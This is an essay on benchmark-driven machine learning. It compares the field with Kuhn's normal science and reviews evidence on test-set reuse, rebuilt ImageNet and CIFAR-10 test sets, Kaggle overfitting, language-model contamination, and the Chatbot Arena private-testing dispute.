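Kuhn's mature sciences took their standards from theories they accepted, whereas machine-learning researchers have agreed on a standard without a common theory. Dotan and Milli point out that a model-type is not a theory and does not consist of hypotheses in any straightforward way. This weakens the comparison less than it may seem to, because a paradigm in Kuhn's narrowest sense is just a problem solution that serves as an example, and he allowed that scientists can agree on such a solution without agreeing on how to interpret it.

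Outsiders also strongly influenced the choice of puzzles. Kuhn wrote that scientists, unlike engineers and many doctors, need not choose problems for their urgency. They can choose problems that suit their tools, and they work mainly for an audience of colleagues. In the speech contests, Koch and Peterson write, DARPA decided which problems mattered, divided them into tasks and offered money in place of the usual academic rewards. Companies later sponsored contests too. But this differs from Kuhn's description only in degree. DARPA chose tasks that researchers had a realistic chance of completing, much as Kuhn's scientists do, and researchers created ImageNet to advance work on computer vision.

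A more serious difference is that machine learning kept the same kind of test through two changes of approach, whereas Kuhn held that rival paradigms in a revolution share no neutral measure. DARPA's contests counted correct words both for systems built on rules and for systems built on statistics. ImageNet's organisers ranked neural networks against the support vector machines that had won the first two contests, and by 2014 nearly all the entries were neural networks. Researchers had to learn a new method without changing their idea of success. The same happened in machine translation. Lotfi and colleagues note that neural networks for translation existed in 1997, but statistical systems dominated for many years, until better hardware, data and training methods allowed the networks to win on the benchmarks.

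The end of a benchmark does not resemble a crisis either. In Kuhn's account, a crisis begins with important puzzles that nobody can solve, whereas a benchmark is saturated when the best models have solved nearly all of its problems. ImageNet's organisers retired the classification contest after 2017, when the winning error rate was less than half a trained person's. Researchers usually then move to a harder test, as when GLUE's designers replaced it with SuperGLUE so that scores would have room to rise again. Kuhn did mention something similar to saturation when he wrote that geometrical optics had stopped supplying research problems and become a tool for engineers.

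Some researchers now speak of a crisis. Hardt writes in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that nobody can be sure what a modern model saw in training, and that researchers are running out of ways to test models that surpass human evaluators. But these are problems with how models are tested, not with deep learning itself, which is where Kuhn's account would have led us to look for a crisis.

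### What one score leaves out

Kuhn thought that scientists have good reasons for changing paradigms. In an essay published in 1977, he listed five values they use to choose between theories. An accurate theory agrees with observations. A consistent theory contradicts neither itself nor other accepted theories. A theory has scope if it explains facts beyond those it was designed to explain, and simplicity if it brings order to things that seemed unrelated. It is fruitful if it leads to new discoveries.

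Two scientists can hold all five values and still disagree, because the values conflict and people interpret them differently. Copernicus's astronomy was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. It also conflicted with the physics of the time, which could not explain how a stone would fall on a moving earth. But it gave a simpler account of why the planets sometimes seem to travel backwards.

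A benchmark score usually measures only accuracy, and only on one collection of cases. Suppose one model has a billion parameters and labels 94 per cent of the test photographs correctly. Another has a million parameters and labels 93 per cent correctly, and it does just as well on photographs from a different camera. The larger model ranks higher on the leaderboard. Scientists who applied Kuhn's values might prefer the smaller one for its simplicity and scope, or they might disagree about which is better. The benchmark's organisers could add photographs from the other camera or a penalty for size, but they would then have to decide how much each should count.

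Fruitfulness is harder to include, because nobody can measure it in advance. Lotfi and colleagues note that support vector machines looked stronger than neural networks on the benchmarks of the late 1990s, so researchers sensibly moved to them, but neural networks eventually proved much more fruitful. Consistency hardly applies, since a model is not a set of claims that could contradict an accepted theory.

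Kuhn thought it useful that scientists weigh these values differently, because some will then take a chance on a new theory while others keep improving the old one. When everyone ranks methods by the same score, fewer people have a reason to take that chance. Koch and Peterson found a small sign of this change in papers, where accuracy tables have largely replaced the learning curves that once showed which methods could learn from little data.

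### Four other readings

Campolo prefers the word "normalizing" to Kuhn's "normal" because he thinks AI research has usually been in conflict, and that benchmarks pacify it by letting people with incompatible theories compete without settling their differences. This view explains how a field with no common theory can look as orderly as a mature science. It also explains why researchers keep replacing saturated benchmarks, since they would otherwise have nothing to compete on and might return to the old arguments. It does not explain why they accept one benchmark and ignore another, and Campolo acknowledges that the scores cannot explain this either. He offers his reading as a hypothesis for others to develop.

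Hardt borrows the slogan "anything goes" from the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, whose *Against Method* (1975) argued that scientists have had to break every methodological rule at some point to make progress. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, which describes the work of Hardt's group, machine learning has largely followed this principle, and only the benchmark moderates what researchers do. In his article, Hardt specifies that anything goes on the training set, and that the test set is for ranking.

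This explains how researchers could abandon support vector machines so quickly, since no methodological rule stopped them. But Feyerabend rejected fixed rules for judging theories as well as for finding them, so he would not have accepted the benchmark's authority. The slogan is also a better description of what researchers are allowed to do than of what they actually do. After 2012, researchers could still use any method, but most newcomers chose deep learning.

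Dotan and Milli argue that the change to deep learning was less neutral than the scores make it look. If one kind of model does better with 10,000 training images and another does better with a million, accuracy can settle which is better only after someone decides how much data a test should provide. PASCAL VOC, the established image contest when ImageNet's began, had 19,737 images in 2010, while ImageNet's had 1,461,406. Jürgen Schmidhuber's team had also won four other vision contests with neural networks in the sixteen months before AlexNet, but those wins had far less effect.

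Dotan and Milli conclude that AlexNet's win led researchers to judge methods in settings where data and computing power are plentiful. They argue that this choice also favoured some social values over others. It gave an advantage to companies that could afford the chips, encouraged the collection of personal data and increased the environmental harm from research.

Dotan and Milli's argument shows that choosing a test is not neutral, but not that ImageNet was unfair to the methods that lost. Its creators published the dataset in 2009, and specialists in support vector machines won the first two contests on it. Dotan and Milli compare disagreement over how to judge model-types to what Kuhn called incommensurability, the lack of a common standard between paradigms. ImageNet was at most a mild case of this, because both sides competed under the same rules.

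The history of engineering offers a closer match than any of these. Edward Constant, in *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980), adapted Kuhn's idea to describe "normal technology", in which engineers improve an accepted kind of device or make it work under more demanding conditions. Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer, developed the idea in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990). In what he called normal design, engineers know from the outset how a device works and what it usually looks like, and they try to build a better one.

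Engineers can improve a design without an adequate theory of how it works. Between 1916 and 1926, William Durand and Everett Lesley of Stanford systematically varied the shapes of model propellers and tested them in a wind tunnel, because designers could not predict precisely enough from theory which would work best. Machine-learning researchers do much the same when they change the number of layers in a network and compare the scores.

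Many of the features of benchmark-driven machine learning that do not fit Kuhn's account are unsurprising if the field is seen as engineering. Engineers expect customers to set the problem. They can compare a propeller aircraft with a jet on speed or fuel consumption, even though the engines are different. Once a device meets a requirement, someone usually asks for more, as the designers of harder benchmarks do.

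The comparison with engineering fails in one respect, because benchmark researchers judge most of their models by a substitute for the job the models are meant to do. Burfoot remarks that it is hard to cheat in engineering, because a bad aeroplane does not take off. But a model can lead a benchmark without being useful to anyone. Netflix, for example, decided not to use the system that won its prize.

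### Is puzzle-solving good for a field?

Philosophers disagreed early on about whether normal science was admirable. Karl Popper accepted that it exists, but in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, a 1970 collection of essays about Kuhn's work, he called it a danger to science. He felt sorry for the normal scientist, who had learned a technique without asking why it worked. Such a person had become an applied scientist, content to solve puzzles. This description would fit a student who raises a benchmark score by half a point and cannot say why the change helped.

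Feyerabend objected in the same book that puzzle-solving does not distinguish science from other activities, since safe-breakers also solve puzzles. He thought Kuhn's description of normal science was equally true of organised crime. He also reported that social scientists believed they had learned from Kuhn to make their subjects scientific by restricting criticism, settling on one theory and starting to solve puzzles. Feyerabend wanted several theories to compete at all times.

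Kuhn replied that scientists who work in detail within an accepted theory eventually find where it is in serious trouble, and so where criticism will do most good. He added that anyone who hoped to create a science by first imposing agreement and then solving puzzles had misunderstood him. In his view, a mature science also had to make predictions, get some of them consistently right and find them hard to improve. Its predictive methods had to rest on a theory that justified them, explained their limits and suggested improvements.

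Machine learning easily meets Kuhn's conditions about prediction, but no theory of deep learning does everything Kuhn requires of one. This gap weakens his defence of normal science when it is applied to benchmarks. He trusted normal science to expose its own faults because scientists know from theory what to expect. A benchmark can show that one method is worse than another, but it gives researchers little reason to worry about a high score they cannot explain. Popper's complaint therefore has more force against benchmark-driven machine learning than against the physics Kuhn knew best.

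DARPA's experience is some evidence on the other side. The agency came close to doing what Kuhn advised against by imposing a form of agreement and then setting people puzzles, and speech recognition improved. But the agreement covered only the test. The teams could still disagree about how speech works and what kind of system to build, which left room for the competition between approaches that Feyerabend wanted.

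### The sense in which the claim holds

The claim that benchmark-driven machine learning is normal science is most convincing for the daily work of deep-learning researchers since AlexNet. They extend an accepted achievement to new problems and, when it fails, look for the fault in the settings, the data or the computing power. Even these researchers have less theory than Kuhn expected of a mature science and are less likely to recognise an anomaly.

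The claim is much weaker for the benchmark method as a whole. Before deep learning took over, benchmarks helped researchers choose between several competing kinds of model. Normal engineering design is a better comparison for this longer history. Deep learning and the benchmark method could also fail separately. Another approach might replace neural networks by beating them on the usual benchmarks, or the benchmarks might stop being informative while neural networks keep improving.

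## Why did benchmarks work when statistics said they should wear out?

Researchers have tested their models on the same few sets of images for years, which in theory should have made the tests unreliable. Every score reveals a little about the correct answers, so a model repeatedly adjusted to raise its score may fit the test set instead of learning the task. David Pallett saw this danger in 1987, when he set the rules for DARPA's speech tests. CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes such as frogs and trucks, has 10,000 test images, and more than 15,000 papers report results on it, according to Hardt's essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Yet when researchers rebuilt CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with new images, the models that did best on the old tests nearly always did best on the new ones.

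### How reuse can spoil a test

Suppose a researcher chooses k models before seeing any results and then scores them all on the same n examples. Chance will flatter some of them. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that one model's measured accuracy misses its true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2nε²). The probability that at least one of the k models misses by that much is at most k times as large. Setting this total equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives

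ε = √(ln(2k/δ) / (2n)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the scores of all k models lie within ε of their true values. For 10,000 examples, 1,000 models and δ = 0.05, ε is about 2.3 percentage points. It would be 1.4 points for a single model and only 3.0 for a million, because ε depends on k only through its logarithm. A test set can therefore evaluate a great many models reliably, provided that nobody uses the earlier scores to choose the later models.

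Researchers do use them, and then the guarantee fails. Imagine a test set of 10,000 examples whose yes-or-no labels come from coin flips, so that no classifier can really do better than 50 per cent. A researcher writes 1,000 classifiers that guess at random. Each scores slightly above or below 50 per cent, typically by about 0.4 points. She reverses the answers of every classifier that scored below half, so that 49.6 per cent becomes 50.4, and then combines all 1,000 by majority vote. On average, about 504 of the votes on a test example are right, with a standard deviation of about 16 between examples, so the majority is right on about 60 per cent of them. On new examples, also labelled by coin flips, the combined classifier is right half the time.

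She did this without seeing any labels. The scores of the original 1,000 classifiers were accurate, with nearly all of them well within 2.3 points of the true values. Only the combined classifier's score was misleading, because she had used the other scores to build it. She chose whether to keep or reverse each of the 1,000 classifiers, so she was in effect choosing among 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations. With that number in place of k, the formula gives a margin of almost 19 points, which is more than enough to allow a false gain of ten.

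*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook by Hardt and Benjamin Recht, describes a similar attack that discards the losing classifiers instead of reversing them. When researchers try k models on n test examples, the false gain can grow in proportion to √(k/n), and the guarantee is worthless once k reaches n. CIFAR-10 passed that point long ago, even counting only one model per paper.

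### New images for old benchmarks

To find out whether this had happened, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for both benchmarks in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), following the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 new pictures from the larger collection its creators had used, and two of the researchers did the job of the original student labellers. For ImageNet, they gathered 10,000 photographs uploaded to Flickr in roughly the same period as the originals and gave Mechanical Turk workers nearly the same instructions as before.

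They then ran a decade's worth of models on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The table shows some of the ImageNet models they ranked. It counts only a model's first guess, a stricter measure than the five guesses allowed in the ImageNet contest.

| Model | Original accuracy (%) | New accuracy (%) | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
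| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors (an older method) | 35.1 | 24.1 | 65 | 65 |

The original scores badly overstated accuracy on very similar photographs. Even with five guesses per image, the best model fell from 96 to 90 per cent, a drop equal to about five years of progress. The models' order, however, stayed nearly the same. The changes at the top mean little, since each new score has a margin of error of about one point and PNASNet and NASNet tied on the new images.

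The scores might have fallen by chance, because years of tuning had fitted the models to the old images, or because the new images were harder. Chance could explain a drop of about one point, but not eleven. If tuning were to blame, the newest models should have lost the most, because their designers had the longest record of earlier scores to learn from. Recht and colleagues found the reverse. Each additional point on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet, and about 1.7 for CIFAR-10. The best CIFAR-10 model lost 2.9 points, while the oldest method in the comparison lost 12.5.

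They therefore suspected that the new images were harder, and tested how much the choice of images could affect accuracy. Each candidate photograph had a selection frequency, the share of workers who agreed that it showed the target object. When they used only the photographs with the highest frequencies, accuracy was about 2 points higher than on the original test set. When they matched the original test set's frequencies as closely as they could, accuracy was about 12 points lower. All these photographs had correct labels, so a small difference in how people filter images can change a score by as much as years of research.

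This doesn't fully explain the drop, because the set that best matched the original in selection frequency was also the set on which models did worst. Only about ten workers judged most of the images, so the match may have been less close than it looked. Recht and colleagues also acknowledge that reuse could have inflated every model's score by about the same amount. Their experiment would not detect this inflation, which would leave the ranking of models unchanged.

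MNIST provided another check because its creators had set aside 50,000 test digits that almost nobody used afterwards. According to *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Chhavi Yadav and Léon Bottou later identified these "lost digits" and found no sign of overfitting when they tested models on them.

### 120 contests on Kaggle

Comparing old and new images always leaves some doubt about whether the two sets are equally hard. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) mostly avoided this problem by studying Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. As in the Netflix Prize, the running leaderboard is scored on a public part of each test set, and a private part decides the winner. Kaggle normally splits the test set at random, and contestants don't know which examples are in which part. If they have fitted their models to the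 public examples, their public scores should be higher than their private ones.

Many people believed that reusing test data often led to overfitting. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) cites Kaggle contests as clear evidence of such overfitting. Hardt worked on that paper and on the later one that tested the belief.

Roelofs and colleagues studied 120 contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In the 34 that used plain accuracy, the average difference between public and private scores was usually less than two points, and the private average was higher about as often as the public one. The five contests with larger differences all had design faults. One did not divide its examples at random, three had a public or private part of only 90 to 209 examples, and the last took its roughly 4,000 brain recordings from just seven people.

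Overfitting should be easiest to find among the leaders, so the researchers also looked at the top tenth of entries. In one contest with more than 24,000 submissions, these entries' public scores were about a point too high. Using a more sensitive statistical test, they found small gaps more often than chance would produce, particularly among the leaders. Reuse probably did some harm, but far less than the ten points in the coin-flip example. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test examples as reasonable protection.

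The researchers deliberately did not study changes in rank, because hundreds of nearly equal entries can change places by chance. Their results show that public scores were close to the truth, but not that the right team won.

The evidence is less reassuring for automated tuning, in which a program tries many settings of a model against the same held-out data and keeps the best. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reports no harmful over-selection in about 60 per cent of such searches, and some in the rest. Testing each setting on several different splits of the data reduced the problem considerably.

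### Why the worst case did not happen

None of this contradicts the mathematics, which describes the worst case for how badly reuse can mislead people. The attack with random classifiers works because the classifiers have nothing in common. Real models are much more alike, and *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) proposes this as one reason that benchmarks lasted. Good image classifiers tend to get the same easy pictures right, and a better one usually gets some harder pictures right too, without losing many of the easy ones. A researcher with a thousand such models has far fewer distinct sets of answers to choose from than she would with a thousand random ones, so she is less likely to find one that fits the test set by accident.

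Having many categories also helps protect a benchmark from overfitting. In a yes-or-no test, anyone who learns that an answer is wrong also knows the right one. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so ruling out one answer still leaves 999 possibilities. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, proved that the most someone deliberately overfitting to the test set can gain from a given number of scores generally shrinks as the number of categories grows.

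Hardt and Avrim Blum offered another explanation, based on what researchers pay attention to. They designed a leaderboard, called the Ladder, that shows a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old best score. With a margin of one point, the best error rate can improve at most 100 times, however many models people submit. The Ladder would defeat the coin-flip attack, because random classifiers would so rarely beat the best score by the margin that the attacker would learn almost nothing about which ones to reverse. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* suggests that researchers follow a similar rule without meaning to, since they tend to publish a model only if it clearly improves on the state of the art.

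The resemblance is only partial, because researchers who have the labels on their own computers see every score, including those they never publish, and can learn from their failures. Recht and colleagues thought their experiments gave little reason to prefer the Ladder explanation to the one based on similar models, and the textbook does not claim that the two explanations together are sufficient. Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" in his essay.

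### Rankings as the product

Hardt concludes that a benchmark's main scientific product is its ranking of models, not their scores. The rebuilt test sets support this conclusion, but they closely resembled the originals. For a stronger test, his group built ImageNot, which the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems describes as a dataset made to differ from ImageNet in everything except size and number of classes. People had checked ImageNet's images by hand, but the group chose ImageNot's images from the web using only the wording of nearby captions, so many labels were wrong. The group then trained the best-known model designs of the ImageNet years from scratch on ImageNot. The designs ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet, and each improved on its predecessors by a similar relative amount.

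Benchmarks often rank models correctly even when some of the labels are wrong. Suppose a test has two possible answers and annotators give the wrong one 20 per cent of the time, at random. A model that is right on 90 per cent of cases will agree with the annotators on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74 per cent. A model that is right on 85 per cent will agree with them on 71 per cent. Both scores are far too low, but the better model still leads. Its lead has shrunk from five points to three, so the organisers need more examples to detect it. Hardt's group proved that when annotators are unreliable, it is best to collect one label for each of many examples, not several labels for each of a few. The argument depends on the errors being random. If annotators regularly mistook wolves for dogs, a model that made the same mistake would score higher for it.

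A researcher choosing between two designs needs a reliable ranking. A ranking is less useful to a post office that wants to know how many addresses a machine will misread, because the best model available may still not be good enough. A stable ranking also does not establish construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure.

The evidence for stable rankings comes mainly from image classification, and from models that differed widely in accuracy. AlexNet and the best model that Recht and colleagues tested were 26 points apart on the original ImageNet images, so a new set of photographs would have to be very unusual to reverse their order. New test data could much more easily reverse a half-point lead that a paper claims as the state of the art.

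### Shared data, shared code and open contests

If test sets wear out so slowly, thousands of people can safely work on the same one, and the method's other advantages have time to build up. The statistician David Donoho argues that the rapid progress others attribute to an approaching superintelligence really comes from three practices that matured together over about a decade: sharing data, sharing code and competing in open challenges. He calls the result "frictionless reproducibility". In fields that work this way, he says, researchers can rerun a colleague's experiment almost at once, and good ideas spread much faster. Lotfi and colleagues think the same lack of friction holds back unfamiliar ideas.

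ImageNet shows how the practices combined. Hardt recounts that trying a new model on it became steadily easier as software grew up around it. Researchers often tested an idea first on CIFAR-10, where experiments needed less computing power, and moved to ImageNet only if it worked. This saved effort because models rank in largely the same order on both benchmarks. The approach has also produced results outside computing. John Jumper and Demis Hassabis won a 2024 Nobel Prize for using machine learning to predict the shapes of proteins, which Freiesleben and Zezulka count as the first Nobel for benchmark-driven research.

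Many statisticians and computer scientists commented on Donoho's article, and the blog post *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity* (2024) lists their comments. Recht's was titled "The Mechanics of Frictionless Reproducibility". In a later post, *metascience of pull requests* (2025), he compares frictionless reproducibility to distributed optimization, in which many computers search for the best solution to one problem and share what they find. He complains there that people around machine learning would rather invent more statistical tests than find out why the practice works so well.

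A climber who always takes the next step upward needs a slope to follow. The comparison also suggests that researchers who work this way will choose problems where a score can guide them and neglect problems that have none. Supporters of benchmarks point out that machine learning has succeeded mainly in fields with shared tests. The tests may have caused the success, but it's also likely that people found it easiest to build tests for problems that were ready to be solved.

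For some problems, researchers can't make steady progress on a public benchmark because nobody can share the data. Netflix replaced its subscribers' names with numbers before releasing their film ratings for its contest. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov still identified some subscribers by comparing the ratings with public reviews on the film website IMDb. *Fairness and Machine Learning* reports that lawsuits and an official inquiry followed, and that Netflix cancelled the second contest it had announced.

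### Language models and unknown training data

Researchers who competed on ImageNet normally trained their models on the same images, so a difference in scores reflected a difference in method. Companies train large language models on huge amounts of web text, and outsiders usually cannot find out what it includes. It may contain the test questions or very similar ones. Training on those questions can give a model the answers, whereas reusing a test set gives researchers indirect hints through the scores.

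This can change the ranking as well as the scores. Suppose model A can answer 70 per cent of a test's 1,000 questions and saw none of them in training. Model B can answer only 60 per cent, but it memorized the answers to 300 of the questions. It gets those 300 right and 60 per cent of the other 700, so it scores 720 to A's 700. The stable rankings on ImageNet are no reassurance, because every model there had roughly the same preparation.

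Hardt proposes training every model a little further on the same practice material for the task before testing it, so that B's head start should matter less. Researchers can do this only if the company gives them enough access to the model. Recht is more pessimistic, and writes that even when a model's parameters are public, people can learn only so much while its original training data remain unknown. The two positions are compatible, since Hardt wants a fair comparison and Recht wants to know what people can learn from a result. A fair comparison after the extra training might show that A is better than B without revealing whether A's design or its data made the difference.

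Language models also attempt many kinds of task, so organisers combine several tests into one ranking. Hardt compares this to an election in which each task counts as a vote, and elections have well-known paradoxes. Suppose model A beats model B on two of three tasks and loses to it on the third. A's average rank is 1.33 and B's is 1.67, so A leads. Now the organisers add two weaker models, which finish below both on the first two tasks but between B and A on the third. A drops to fourth on that task and its average rank becomes 2.0, so B now leads with 1.67, although neither model's scores have changed. Hardt's group found that adding weak models can reorder the leaders on popular benchmarks in this way, and that rankings are more sensitive to such irrelevant changes when the tasks are more varied. Organisers can average scores instead of ranks, as GLUE's did, but then tasks with widely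 spread scores affect the ranking more than the others.

The problem Hardt considers most serious arises when models become better than the people who grade them. Researchers can use one language model to judge another, but such judges favour their own answers. Statisticians can correct some of this bias by having people grade a small number of the answers and comparing their verdicts with the judge's. But Hardt reports that when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best possible correction helps no more than doubling the number of human-checked answers would. A team with 500 such answers would do at least as well by checking 500 more by hand, if it could still find people able to tell which answers were right.

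## What do critics say benchmark culture misses?

ImageNet rankings held up when researchers tested the models on new photographs, but those models had all been trained on the same images and differed widely in accuracy. Many published comparisons meet neither condition, and critics have traced some celebrated leads to better tuning or to private trial runs. Other critics accept the rankings but object to what people infer from them, or to the work researchers give up to climb them. Organisers can fix some of these faults by changing a rule or a dataset, but others are inherent in judging research by a score.

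### Unequal comparisons

*Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reviews 107 papers that re-examined how researchers evaluate models, in areas from machine translation to recommender systems. It divides the faults into failures of internal validity, which make comparisons on the benchmark itself unreliable, and failures of external validity, which appear when someone applies a result to another dataset or to practical use.

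Many of the internal faults come from details that papers leave out. One study of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for successful actions, ran several implementations of the same method on the same simulated running task. The best earned an average reward of nearly 2,000, while another earned 500. Scoring can vary too. Translation researchers have long used the BLEU score, which measures how much of a machine translation's wording also appears in a human one. Settings that papers often omit, such as whether the scoring program ignores capital letters, can together change the score by as much as 1.8 points. On one translation leaderboard, the top two systems were 0.14 points apart.

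Researchers also tend to tune their own method more carefully than the methods they compare it with. When others later tuned the older methods just as carefully, some reported advances disappeared. In recommender systems, carefully tuned matrix factorization, a simple older technique, beat all the newer methods in the comparison. In document search, a method from 2004 was still better than every neural network developed for the task by 2019.

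Benchmark scores don't show why one method beats another, so they can lead a field to pursue the wrong idea. PPO, a popular reinforcement learning method, outperforms its predecessor, TRPO. Several small refinements in PPO's code, which TRPO's lacked, contributed more to the improvement than the new algorithm did, but someone who read only the scores would have credited the algorithm.

None of this counts against benchmarks as such. Organisers can supply one scoring program for everyone, and reviewers can insist on equal tuning effort. The critics found most of these faults by rerunning experiments on shared data, which Donoho counts among the method's advantages. Liao and colleagues also agree that a decade of reusing popular test sets has caused little or no overfitting. But the same faults turned up in one field after another, most likely because whoever runs a comparison benefits when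 the rival method is weak. Better software won't remove that incentive, because it comes from competing for the state of the art.

### Who picks the tasks?

The result of even a careful comparison depends on which tasks the benchmark includes. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) took the scores of about 55 language models on the eight tasks of SuperGLUE and ranked the models again on each of the 70 possible sets of four tasks. Six different models came first on at least one set, and the sets produced nearly 60 different top-three rankings.

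They call this a lottery, which is a little strong, since some 49 of the 55 models never ranked first under any choice of four tasks. Changing the tasks seems mostly to have reshuffled the leaders, whose scores are often too close for their order to mean much.

Their results for video games are more worrying. They ranked seven methods on 46 Atari games and compared the ranking on each game with the overall ranking, using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The correlation averaged about 0.49. Ties aside, this means that a single game and the overall ranking put two methods in the same order about three times in four, compared with half the time by chance. On the Long Range Arena, a set of tests with very long inputs, the model that came first overall did not come first on any of the five tasks that Dehghani and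 colleagues list separately. A model can get the best average by doing no task badly, so someone with only one task may be better off with a model that specializes in it.

The choice of tasks can also favour one kind of model over another. Almost all of GLUE's tasks ask a model to relate two pieces of text, which particularly suits the transformer's design. Dehghani and colleagues think that other equally plausible and practical tasks might have led researchers to develop different networks. But reviewers had come to expect GLUE results, and every widely cited paper they checked on improving transformer language models included them.

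Researchers without a standard benchmark face the problem too. In recommender systems and parts of reinforcement learning, they have more freedom to choose their own tests, so they can pick ones that suit their model. A shared benchmark at least fixes the choice of test before anyone knows who will gain from it. Dehghani and colleagues themselves call benchmarks indispensable.

Organisers could publish the score on every task and let readers decide which tasks matter. That would be more honest than reporting a single average, but it would often leave no clear winner, and DARPA's speech contests settled arguments because everybody could see who had won.

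### Private trials on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, ranks chatbots by the votes of users, who compare answers from two unnamed chatbots. The organisers turn the votes into scores with a statistical model that accounts for the strength of each opponent. On the usual scale, a chatbot that leads another by 100 points should win about 64 per cent of their contests.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed two million of these contests. They found that a few companies were testing many unreleased versions of their models on the site and could choose to publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten in the first three months of 2025. They found no academic laboratory doing the same.

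The practice raises scores even if the versions are all equally good, because each measured score is partly luck. Suppose a company enters identical copies of one model, and each score has a standard error of 10 points. On average, the better of two copies will score about 6 points above the true value, the best of ten about 15 points above it, and the best of 27 about 20.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the site itself. They entered two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine others between them. (Several of the researchers work for Cohere, the company that makes these models and competes on the leaderboard.)

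LMArena, which runs the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. Its operators said that their rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any company could enter as many versions as the site had room for. The two identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so they thought the experiment had shown only ordinary noise. They estimated that a company that tested 50 versions would gain about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this advantage would shrink to zero as new votes came in.

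The point about noise does not answer the complaint, since a company benefits from noise when it enters many copies and keeps the luckiest. LMArena has a stronger argument about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. Both figures depend on how much they assumed the versions would vary. A model with an 11-point lead wins only about 52 per cent of votes, but that lead could still move it up a few places, given that four models fitted into the 17 points between the identical copies.

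New votes gradually remove the luck from a score, but a company still benefits from having chosen the version voters like best from many that really differ. LMArena sees this selection as a service because it helps companies find their best model. The software developer Simon Willison objects that a company that can quietly withdraw its failures has a strong incentive to game the system, and that the public never learns how often its models do badly.

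Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to stop companies from withdrawing scores, and suggested letting them test no more than three versions at a time. LMArena accepted neither proposal in its reply, but promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, it would label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. LMArena (2025) also promised, in a later leaderboard policy, to record changes of method in a public log.

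The second half of the dispute is about data. Companies can collect the questions that people ask their models on the site. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models with public parameters together received about 30 per cent. To test how training on such data affects performance, they trained a model on a mixture of examples and raised the Arena's share from zero to 70 per cent. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test of similar questions, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but its performance on other tasks improved little.

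LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as its judge, so the result doesn't show how people would vote. Singh and colleagues point to a correlation of 98.6 per cent between ArenaHard results and human votes. That correlation might be weaker for a model trained on this kind of question. So far, the experiment shows that a company can make a model much better at one style of test without making it much better at anything else.

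*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes further, concluding that such leaderboards measure how persuasive typical users find a model's answers rather than how well the model performs long tasks with real consequences. Singh and colleagues' evidence is mainly about which companies had access to what, so it supports this conclusion only indirectly. The site's design supports it better, because a voter who asks a medical question may be unable to tell which of two confident answers is right.

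### From a score to an ability

Raji, Bender and colleagues stated the general objection in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021). They argue that no dataset can measure general ability in vision or language, because each is a particular collection that particular people made for their own purposes. Researchers often treated ImageNet and GLUE as if they measured such ability. Raji and colleagues would still use benchmarks for narrower, clearly described tasks.

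Narrow tasks can mislead too. Liao and colleagues describe models that scored well at detecting collapsed lungs in X-ray images. In most of the training images that showed a collapsed lung, the patient already had a chest drain, which is a treatment for the condition, and the models had learned to look for the drain. Their performance fell by more than 20 per cent on images without a drain, which came from the patients who needed a diagnosis. On another test, which asked questions about pictures, a program could get 87 per cent of the questions beginning "Do you see a" right by always answering yes.

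These are failures of construct validity, because the test did not measure the property its name suggested. Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow the idea from psychological testing and ask what else must be true before a score supports a claim about an ability. The score alone describes how a model did on one dataset, by one metric. Someone who claims that the model can detect collapsed lungs must also assume that the learning problem represents the medical one, that the metric rewards what doctors care about, and that the images resemble those of future patients. The lung models failed because the last assumption was false, which nobody could have discovered from the scores.

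Researchers can test some of these assumptions by trying the same models on other data. Models rank in much the same order on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, but those more accurate on ImageNet were not likely to do better on chest X-rays, even after further training on X-rays. However, Liao and colleagues sampled 103 papers from four leading conferences and found that over 65 per cent used three datasets or fewer.

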